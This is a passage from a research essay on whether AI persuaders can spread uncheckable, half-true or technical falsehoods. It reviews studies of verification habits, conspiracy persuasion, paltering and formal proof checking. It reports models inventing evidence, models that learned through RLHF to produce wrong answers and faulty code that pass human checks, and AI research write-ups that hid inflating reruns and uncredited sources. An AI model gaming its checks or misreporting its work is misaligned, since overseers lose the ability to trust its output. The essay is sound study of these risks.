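
More importantly, the experiments were about beliefs that people already held, often strongly. They suggest that an AI could easily reinforce an untestable belief or help someone defend it. But nobody in the experiments tried to convince an atheist that God exists or talk a neutral person into a new untestable belief. In the first experiment, highly religious people were the ones who responded to the idea that their belief was untestable, so the result gives little reason to think that untestable claims attract people who don't already believe them.

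### What liars leave out

Details make a liar's story more convincing but also give investigators something to check. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, therefore predicted that liars would avoid checkable details where they could. "I paid for lunch by card at the library café" is checkable, while "I sat by the canal and thought about my sister" is not. The researchers asked 38 people to describe a recent half-hour either truthfully or falsely. The liars gave fewer checkable details than the truth tellers and about as many uncheckable ones.

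In a second experiment, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, in *The verifiability approach*, had 44 people commit a mock crime while another 43 did nothing wrong. They warned half the participants that someone would look at whether their statements could be verified. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, later repeated that part of the experiment with 72 people in the Netherlands. The liars stole an exam paper and then had to claim that they had been going about their normal business on campus. These are the average numbers of details in a statement:

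| | Truth tellers | Liars |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable details, original experiment | 17.9 | 7.0 |
| Checkable details, replication | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Uncheckable details, replication | 17.6 | 13.8 |

The replication confirmed the main prediction, but the effect was less than half as large (0.50 standard deviations, compared with 1.14). At that size, a randomly chosen truth teller would give more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar about 64% of the time, only moderately more than the 50% expected by chance.

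Two reviews of the wider research found effects of similar size. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) found that liars gave fewer checkable details than truth-tellers, by 0.49 standard deviations. *The verifiability approach* (2021), which covered 1,532 participants, put the difference at 0.42. Neither found good evidence that liars give more uncheckable details, so liars evidently leave out checkable details without adding uncheckable ones to compensate.

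A careful listener would therefore be right to trust a story slightly less if it contained nothing checkable. Trained coders counted the details in the replication, so the counts show how liars write but not whether listeners actually trust such stories less. A listener might do just as well by noticing how detailed a story is, because the total number of details separated liars from truth tellers better than the number of checkable details did, in both the replication and the original experiment.

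This clue may well not work on an AI. Truthful people have memories to draw on, and liars worry about getting caught. A chatbot has no memory of a historical event whichever side it argues, and it can produce a name, a date or a reference for a false claim as easily as for a true one. It may also have been trained to convince people, and the first of the two reviews found that the difference in checkable details was smaller when participants had an incentive to appear credible. None of these experiments tested an AI, so this is an inference.

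Chatbots do invent specifics. One of the eight people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) described following an AI's links to fake websites and to sites that did not exist. But when an AI supports an uncheckable claim with an invented reference, the claim becomes easier to expose, provided the listener checks the reference.

### How often people check

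People rarely follow the links that an AI provides. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Google showed an AI summary for 12,593 of their 68,879 searches. The users clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

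Pew's figure probably understates how often people check, because it covers only the first three sources in each summary and many searches are about things that hardly need checking. Still, people report clicking far more often. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, a survey in six countries, 33% of those who had seen AI answers to their searches said they always or often clicked the links, and another 37% sometimes did. If a third of people clicked a source in even a quarter of the summaries they saw, the overall rate would be about 8%. The samples differ, but people probably overestimate how often they click.

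Students checked few references even when their task was to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates question nine AI systems and evaluate the answers. The students checked ChatGPT's references most often, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. They were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from systems whose references were less accurate. These percentages are rough because the study had so few students.

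Counting clicks on an AI's own links also misses other ways of checking. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants could question a chatbot, open the links it gave them or visit other web pages. They most often used other web pages, and many never opened the chatbot's links. In Warren and colleagues' May 2025 survey of 1,000 American AI users, the most common way to verify an answer was also to look for more information online. About 95% said they sometimes verified answers, 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did.

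People's reasons for checking matter as much as how often they check. On a scale from 1 to 5, the people in that survey gave an average of 3.1 to the statement that they don't fact-check AI answers unless something seems obviously false. Even people who check regularly might therefore miss a plausible falsehood. Polished work may also make people less careful. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), which covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, found that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when the AI was producing something like a document or an app. But the company could see only the conversations, and some users may have tested the result elsewhere.

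Many listeners, then, are nearly as unlikely to catch a checkable falsehood as an uncheckable one. The difference grows as an AI invents more details. If a listener looks up one in every 20 details at random, a single invented detail has a 5% chance of being caught, but the chance of catching at least one of ten is about 40%. The real chance of catching one of ten is probably lower on average, because some people check several details and others check none. One discovery can still weaken the AI's case a lot, because listeners who learn that an AI has been wrong become warier of what it says next.

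### Why a careful listener might not be persuaded

Uncheckable claims could also be harder to argue, because a careful listener has little reason to change their mind if the persuader can offer nothing to test. Conway and Schaller make a similar argument about scientists in *On the Verifiability of Evolutionary Psychological Theories* (2002). They say that people are "intuitive verificationists", who want evidence that a theory is right and care little about whether anyone could prove it wrong.

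Their formula for the support that a result gives a hypothesis multiplies how well the two match by how implausible the other explanations are, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the match is 0.9 and the other explanations have a plausibility of 0.2, the support is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The support for a broader theory is that number multiplied by how clearly the hypothesis follows from the theory and by how implausible it is that the hypothesis follows from a rival theory instead. If those last two factors are 0.9 and 0.5, the support falls to 0.32.

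Conway and Schaller use the finding that men tend to prefer younger partners as an example. An evolutionary theory predicts this, but so does a theory about modern social roles, so the finding supports each theory less. The evolutionary theory also requires people to accept a story about the distant past, an extra step that weakens its support further. If no evidence could settle a claim, some rival explanation always fits just as well, so the claim should get almost no support.

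This is a theory about how scientists become convinced, and Conway and Schaller did not test it experimentally. It is compatible with Friesen and colleagues' results, because people may demand evidence before accepting a new belief but be glad that nobody can test one they already hold.

The experiments with AI persuaders give only indirect evidence. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude had no clear advantage on forecasts. But the quiz banned web searches, so it compared claims that nobody could check yet with claims that the listeners weren't allowed to check. A better experiment would use the same claim for everyone and tell half the listeners that they could look up the evidence afterwards.

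In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations persuaded more people to accept false answers than one-line hints did, so reasons seem to matter. But conversation offers more than checkable support, and some listeners ended up with the false answer after the hint alone.

The case for resisting a claim is strongest when no evidence could settle it, because the speaker can't know the answer either. It is weakest when the speaker might have evidence that the listener lacks. For example, a patient who can't read a scan still has good reason to believe a radiologist who can.

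## Do invented facts persuade better than true facts arranged to mislead?

A persuader can support a false claim with invented evidence or with half-truths. Costello and colleagues came closest to comparing the two. They had found that an AI could talk unsure people into a conspiracy theory roughly as easily as it could talk them out of one, so they repeated the experiment with an AI that was told not to lie.

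### Conspiracy theories with and without lies

Their four experiments had 3,996 American participants. The first used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards. The second used the standard GPT-4o, but its safeguards made almost no difference, and it argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was asked to. In both experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. The third used the standard model again, but the instructions required it to argue truthfully and to aim for accuracy as well as persuasion.

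Another AI system with access to the web scored the specific factual claims from 0 to 100 for accuracy. This table counts a claim as false if it scored below 40:

| Experiment | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | False claims made for the theory | Fall in belief when the AI argued against the theory | False claims made against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 13.6 points | 26.5% | 12.1 points | 11.8% |
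| Standard model | 11.9 points | 22.8% | 12.9 points | 4.5% |
| Accurate arguments only | 4.6 points | 5.9% | 11.0 points | 4.0% |

The instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief by more than half. Arguments against the theories were still nearly as effective, and the drop in their effect from 12.9 to 11.0 points could be chance. This makes sense because nearly all the theories were false. When the researchers fact-checked them the same way, 91% scored below 40 and only 2% scored 60 or more.

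The AI also made some false claims when arguing against the theories, but it doesn't seem to have needed them, since it made far fewer in the second experiment than in the first and persuaded people just as well. Inventing evidence therefore seems to help mainly when the AI is arguing for something false.

Even when the AI was free to lie, the truth may have been more likely to change people's minds by a large amount, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory persuaded many people that it might be true, while arguments against it led a smaller number to largely give it up. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested again.

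### Refusals and weaker arguments

Telling the AI to be accurate made it less effective at promoting theories in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really try, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points on average. In the others it did argue for the theory, but its effect was only 64% as large as the standard model's.

The rise in belief shrank by about seven points, from 11.9 to 4.6. Weaker arguments account for a little over four of those points, the drop from 11.9 to 7.6 (64% of 11.9). The other three come from conversations in which the AI didn't follow its instructions. About two of those three arose because the AI talked people out of the theory instead of leaving their beliefs unchanged.

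For an earlier version of the paper, Costello and colleagues read 60 of those conversations and found that the AI often began by arguing for the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts, so "refusal" is not quite the right word. GPT-4.5 had a similar problem with the sourdough question.

The estimate for weaker arguments is rough. The AI may have kept arguing mainly for the theories with the most true evidence behind them, in which case the instruction weakened its arguments more than the 64% suggests. The third experiment also used different participants, who averaged about 48 years old, compared with 59 in the first two. But they were about as easy to talk out of a theory as the earlier groups, so they probably weren't harder to persuade in general. Balancing accuracy against persuasion could also have made the AI more cautious, although this didn't noticeably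 weaken its arguments against the theories.

A few false claims also remained. The AI made about a dozen checkable claims per conversation, so a rate of 5.9% means that most conversations promoting a theory contained one false claim or none, compared with about three before. Those few falsehoods probably don't account for all of the persuasion. In the earlier version of the paper, the most accurate quarter of conversations in each experiment still raised belief in the theory by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points. These conversations may not be typical, though, because it was presumably easier for the AI to stay accurate when a theory had some truth in it.

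### Newer models and different theories

The fourth experiment tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2, each with its developer's usual safeguards and with instructions that again allowed it to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. Across the newer models as a group, Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for arguing the truth, so greater capability alone did not make the truth easier to argue.

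GPT-5.2's refusals show that a developer can build an effective safeguard against this kind of request, but not that the model would refuse to defend other falsehoods. Its predecessor, GPT-5, never abandoned an assigned answer in the quiz conversations run by Jones and colleagues, where the false answers were about things like helium balloons. A safeguard that recognises conspiracy theories may not catch ordinary mistakes.

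People also liked the AI better when it argued for their theory than when it argued against it. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and gave it higher scores for telling them things they hadn't heard before (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose by slightly more. The second experiment produced much the same pattern. Participants had picked theories they half believed, so an AI that supported the theory was partly agreeing with them, and an AI that can make up evidence can always offer something new.

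According to one sentence in the paper, the ratings pooled across experiments favoured the AI that argued against the theories. That contradicts the first two experiments and the paper's abstract and discussion, so it is probably a slip.

The size of the effect also depended on the theory. The estimated gap in belief change between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it was 38.7 points for 9/11 theories and 18.3 for theories about Area 51, the secretive American air base. Across all theories in the first experiment, the gap was about 26 points. Each gap combines the rise in belief from arguments in favour with the fall from arguments against, so a large one shows that beliefs about a theory are easy to change, but not how much an AI can raise them.

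One guess is that 9/11 gives both sides more material to argue from, since investigators, engineers and journalists have documented that day in great detail, while little is publicly known about what goes on at Area 51. People also chose their own theories, so those who picked 9/11 may have differed from those who picked Area 51.

### How true statements support a false conclusion

When the AI had to be accurate, its individual claims were almost equally truthful whether it argued for the theories or against them, with average scores of 85.6 and 89.9 respectively.

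In Bayesian terms, true facts can mislead someone who treats a selection as a fair sample. Suppose 80% of a good restaurant's reviews are favourable, compared with 40% of a bad one's. Five favourable reviews picked at random have a likelihood ratio of 32 (2⁵), so a diner who thought the restaurant had a 50% chance of being good should now think 97%. But if the owner picked the five reviews, they are almost no evidence that the restaurant is good, because a bad restaurant with a few dozen reviews could easily supply five genuine favourable ones.

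A language model is trained on so much text that it can find some true facts in favour of nearly any conclusion. Participants in the conspiracy experiments knew that what they read might be inaccurate, but not that the AI had been instructed to argue for one side. A listener who suspects this can ask whether the AI could have said much the same if the conclusion were false. If so, the facts are weak evidence, even if they are true.

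Psychologists call the deliberate use of true statements to mislead "paltering". *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on it, mostly about negotiation. The paper distinguishes paltering from lying by omission, which is failing to mention a relevant fact, and from ordinary lying, which uses false statements. If a car has been in a crash, a seller who doesn't mention it is lying by omission, while a seller who is asked about accidents and truthfully replies that the car passed its inspection last month is paltering.

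Rogers and colleagues found that paltering, or misleading people with true statements, was common among negotiators and could get them a better deal. Fradera describes an experiment in which a buyer hid commercial plans and a large budget from a seller. When participants learned the truth, they thought paltering was as bad as lying and didn't want to do business again with someone who had done either. Users might react the same way to a chatbot that misled them with true facts, but only if they found out.

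Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, has been accused of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* is a page on which her collaborators record who handled the data for this paper. The page's existence is not evidence that anything is wrong with the results.

Half-truths can also do more damage than lies because they reach more people. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines affected people's willingness to get vaccinated. They showed survey participants headlines from 130 stories, measured how each headline changed participants' intentions, and used the results to predict the effects of the other links. They combined those predictions with Facebook's figures on how many people had seen each link.

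MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that stories fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view than unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine, but received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, flagged stories lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while the unflagged stories lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The most-viewed link was a mainstream news story about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. The article said that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline implied that the vaccine was to blame. The story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together.

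The strongest predictor of a headline's effect was how dangerous it made the vaccine sound. This may be why the flagged stories were more persuasive per view, since someone inventing a story can make the danger as great as they like. The 46-fold difference is less certain. It depends on predictions from headlines and on what people said they intended to do, and Facebook's policy was to show flagged posts to fewer people. It also has little bearing on a private conversation with a chatbot, where a lie reaches as many people as a half-truth does.

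### Does it matter whether the facts are true?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss British political issues with 76,977 people. They then used AI to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and compared a sample of the results with the judgements of professional fact-checkers. The models argued for positions on policy questions, such as whether to raise a tax. These positions aren't straightforwardly true or false, but the factual claims used to support them can be.

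Hackenburg and colleagues gave AI models eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. On average, strategies that produced one more checkable claim per conversation shifted opinions by a further 0.3 points.

But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o focused on facts and evidence, it also became less accurate. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten when it used other strategies, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. It therefore made many more false claims, but also about twice as many accurate ones, and either increase could explain why it was more persuasive.

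Hackenburg and colleagues found that one model, Llama 3.1 405B, was no more persuasive when told to use fabricated information than when told to use real facts (if anything, it did 0.7 points worse). This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all versions of the experiment, they also found that, for a given number of claims, AIs were no more persuasive when more of the claims were false. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that the falsehoods are a side effect of trying to supply a lot of facts, because models eventually run out of reliable ones and fill in with weaker or less accurate material.

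A later set of experiments supports the idea that quantity matters more than truth. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), newer models competed with people on ten British policy questions. The models shifted opinions by about 14 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people, 6.9 for professional charity canvassers and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. After practising against the AI, they reached 9.7 points. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

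The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Counting only the accurate claims accounted for 75%, though one would expect a higher figure than 89% if false claims were useless.

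But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The debaters who had practised made fewer than five checkable claims per conversation, by the researchers' count, and still did as well as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. Perhaps they chose better claims, or something else about talking to them persuaded listeners.

Listeners were hardly more likely to think a persuader had "lied or made things up" when more of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one). They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. This is not very surprising, since people rarely look up what an AI tells them, even in ordinary use.

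These results seem to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where a ban on lying made the AI much less persuasive. The difference is probably due to what the AI had to argue for. On a question like whether to raise a tax, there are plenty of true facts on both sides, so a persuader has little need to invent any. A false conspiracy theory has less true evidence behind it, and that evidence tends to be weaker. The AI said almost as much under the ban, still making about 12 checkable claims per conversation (counting both sides of the argument), but the claims it could honestly make for a theory weren't as good.

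An invented fact is probably no more convincing than an equally striking true one, but a persuader can invent whatever fact the argument needs. This should matter most for falsehoods that have little true evidence in their favour. Reasoning puzzles may be an extreme case, because few true statements point to the wrong answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, nearly all the AI's defences of wrong answers contained something false. But true facts alone still raised belief in conspiracy theories by several points in a conversation of about five minutes, and a ban on false statements would not prevent that.

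### Corrections and public posts

The beliefs the AI created were easy to correct immediately afterwards. After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI might have deceived them. They then talked to another copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant was 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, 99% sure after talking to the AI, and 10% sure after the correction.

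It isn't clear how much of this was due to the rebuttals and how much to learning that the AI had been dishonest. Outside an experiment, few people get either. The researchers had to correct everyone, so they couldn't find out how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The political experiments give some idea, because when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Arguments against conspiracy theories may hold up better. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo cut believers' confidence by about 20%, and that the effect was still there two months later.

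People were also less willing to repeat what the AI had told them than to believe it. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory had a large effect on what people would post, but arguments for it had little. GPT-5.2's refusals probably explain some of the difference, because the main analysis counted them as conversations in favour of a theory. People may also worry about looking foolish if they post a conspiracy theory, even one they have started to believe. If so, an AI could mislead many people privately without much sign of it online.

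Half-truths may be harder to correct than inventions, because correcting one requires knowing what the persuader left out. The correcting AI was told to find and rebut false claims, but a half-truth may not contain any. Costello and colleagues warn that fact-checkers, and AI systems that monitor other AIs for deception, could have the same problem.

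## Are technical falsehoods harder to catch?

Unlike a half-truth, a technical falsehood contains an error that someone with enough knowledge and patience could find.

### Short checks and long checks

The sourdough claim is tempting but takes only one line of arithmetic to refute. Halving back from the full jar on day 10 gives half a jar on day 9, a quarter on day 8 and only 1/32 on day 5. People who get it wrong usually could have done this arithmetic but didn't think to.

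Suppose a derivation has 300 steps, and step 140 has a minus sign where there should be a plus, so two terms that should add up to 2*x* cancel to zero. Every later step follows correctly from the mistake, and the conclusion may look reasonable. A reader who checks 30 steps at random has a one in ten chance of including the bad one. Even checking all 300 may not be enough to identify the error, because readers also make mistakes. If they wrongly suspect one sound step in every hundred, they will have about three false alarms to sort out from the real error.

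A check can also be short but hard to find. One example is the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is a prime number for every whole number *n*. The formula gives primes for every *n* from 0 to 39, but when *n* is 40, it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone who tests a dozen small values will become more convinced of the false claim, even though trying 40 would refute it in a minute.

Technical falsehoods therefore vary a lot in how easy they are to catch. Jones and colleagues used questions that people could discuss in five minutes, so their results mostly apply to short checks. Long arguments are a bigger worry for oversight, especially obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither the judge nor the opponent can locate.

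### Equations and brain scans

Some listeners can't follow a technical argument, so they may judge it by how technical it looks. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested this in 2008 with explanations of psychological findings. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation said that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. A bad one restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to either explanation.

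Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. But adding irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students. It did not improve the experts' ratings of the bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of the good ones.

Later experiments suggest that the jargon isn't essential. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes one in which any mention of the brain was enough. When people compared two explanations, they usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one included neuroscience. People also tend to prefer longer explanations, according to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, but several studies cited by Väth and colleagues found that extra length doesn't explain the effect of neuroscience.

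The effect has held up fairly well, although it is small. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and about 13,800 participants, found a mild but clear effect among laypeople. Väth and colleagues added two studies of their own. In the first, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the finding about knowledge, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
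|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Much as with the experts in 2008, irrelevant neuroscience lowered the students' ratings of the good explanation and hardly raised their ratings of the bad one. But this was only one item, and the results varied considerably from year to year. The second study tested 430 people, from school leavers to neuroscience professors, using 18 findings. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, and it did not clearly help bad explanations more than good ones.

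Meaningless mathematics can have a similar effect. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two real research abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job seekers. To one of the two, chosen at random, Eriksson added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. This is how much higher people rated the abstract with the equation:

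| Field of degree | Participants | Advantage of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| All | 200 | 4.7 points |

Only the last three figures are statistically distinguishable from zero, and 16 people are too few to show whether medical training helps. People who had read more than 100 papers were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training couldn't evaluate the equation, but acknowledges that the groups may have differed in other ways.

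The results for non-experts fit the dual-process prediction about padding, although readers may also take the words "brain scans indicate" as a sign that someone has done research, which is a reason to trust an explanation slightly more. Padding alone probably doesn't make a false claim much more convincing. The equation raised ratings by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and participants rated quality or satisfaction, not whether they believed something.

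The experts also had an easy task, because they could dismiss the decoration as soon as they saw that it was irrelevant. An AI can write technical material that is relevant to the question and wrong in only one place. Expertise may then help less, unless the expert has time to go through the argument.

### Training on human approval

An AI may become better at hiding errors without anyone intending it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters can't always tell when an answer is wrong, the training also rewards wrong answers that look right.

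Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with two small models. One answered questions about passages several thousand words long and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. People judged whether each model's answers were right, both before and after it was trained with RLHF. Thirty-five people judged the reading answers, and they had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged the programs, and they had ten minutes for each and could run the code.

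| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The training barely improved the models' actual accuracy. In the first row, people did worse than chance. They did make an effort, using the full three minutes on the reading questions and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

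The reading model invented evidence even before the training, but afterwards its inventions were more convincing and its arguments more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which made the error easy to spot.

The programming result shows how training can lead a model to write faulty code that passes a short check. In a pilot study, people tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple inputs. To imitate them, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of the tests for its problem, which had 34 on average. The trained model then wrote faulty programs that passed all three to five of the evaluators' own tests. Its code was also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on those tests.

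Programming is more technical than reading comprehension, yet people accepted fewer wrong programs than wrong reading answers, both before and after the training. The tasks differed in too many ways for a proper comparison, but the result suggests that whether a claim is technical matters less than whether the judge has the knowledge, time and tools to check it.

When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were correct, the models misled people far less, so the flawed reward was probably the cause. The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the model that had learned to do so through ordinary training.

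These models were tiny by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. But a larger Google model that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to fool an AI judge in much the same way.

### False theorems and wrong signs

Models also defend mathematical falsehoods when nobody has told them to deceive. *BrokenMath* (2025) altered advanced problems from 2025 competitions so that the statements to be proved were false. Experts refined the altered problems, and another AI model judged the answers. GPT-5, the best model tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. *BrokenMath* warns that proofs of false statements are often convincing and that expert mathematicians have to check them by hand.

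Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and may do better. The 29% measures how often the model went along with a false premise, not how often a reader would have believed the proof.

In a more recent case, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, written by an internal model and covering 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

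Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, a rate of 0.4%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts another 14 that had needed repairs by 10 October, and notes that this is normal in advanced mathematics. With those included, the rate is still only 2.4%, though that excludes errors readers haven't found yet. The release is mainly an impressive set of results, but it also shows how much checking such work needs. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which are often quick to check once found. Most of the others were general proofs, where a reader has to follow the whole argument.

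### Research write-ups

In empirical research, a report may mislead without containing a wrong step. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training AI. The researchers compared the results with a technique that people had recently published and the models had not seen.

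Neither model came close to matching the human technique's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after accounting for the slowdown and excluding the gains from repeated runs. Fable's method brought no improvement.

The write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, and the best of several such runs can make a useless method look good by chance. For example, if a method's score varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many runs there were. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, and only for some of the measures, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail but barely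 acknowledged the earlier work they were based on.

Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", which makes them half-truths on a technical subject. The transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores, but the researchers don't know how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique, which it had probably seen in training. It did not mention the technique in its account. An informed reader could have recognised the method's source, but others might have taken it for a discovery.

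### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can write a proof in the programming language Lean instead of relying on whether it seems convincing. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and what has already been proved. If a wrong sign makes a step invalid, the check fails, however confident or fluent the author is. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the language.

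Until recently, few mathematicians translated their proofs into Lean because it took so much work, but AI has made it easier. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI provided Lean versions of many of its proofs and promised more. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

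The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people began to worry that an AI might exploit one to pass off a false proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. The main defence is to run the proof through several independently written checkers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote a checker with a formal proof of its correctness, and the Lean community used it to help confirm an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

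The computer can't confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in English. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a theorem that 2 − *n* is never negative when *n* is a natural number. A paper that reported this as a fact about ordinary subtraction would be wrong, even though its proof had passed every check. A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its conditions.

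Such mismatches do happen. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website's audit of its own 26 Lean files. Six separate checkers accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site, since corrected, claimed more than the files proved. In October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements for the OpenAI results matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that the tests it recommends for AI-written Lean code had still not been done systematically.

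With a formal proof, a reader can check the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses instead of following hundreds of pages of argument. These may take a few lines for a famous problem or many pages for a specialised one. The reader still needs to know the subject, and a judge who doesn't would have to trust someone else to compare the formal statement with the original claim.

The definitions matter beyond any single proof, because later work builds on them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that a badly executed one would probably do lasting damage.

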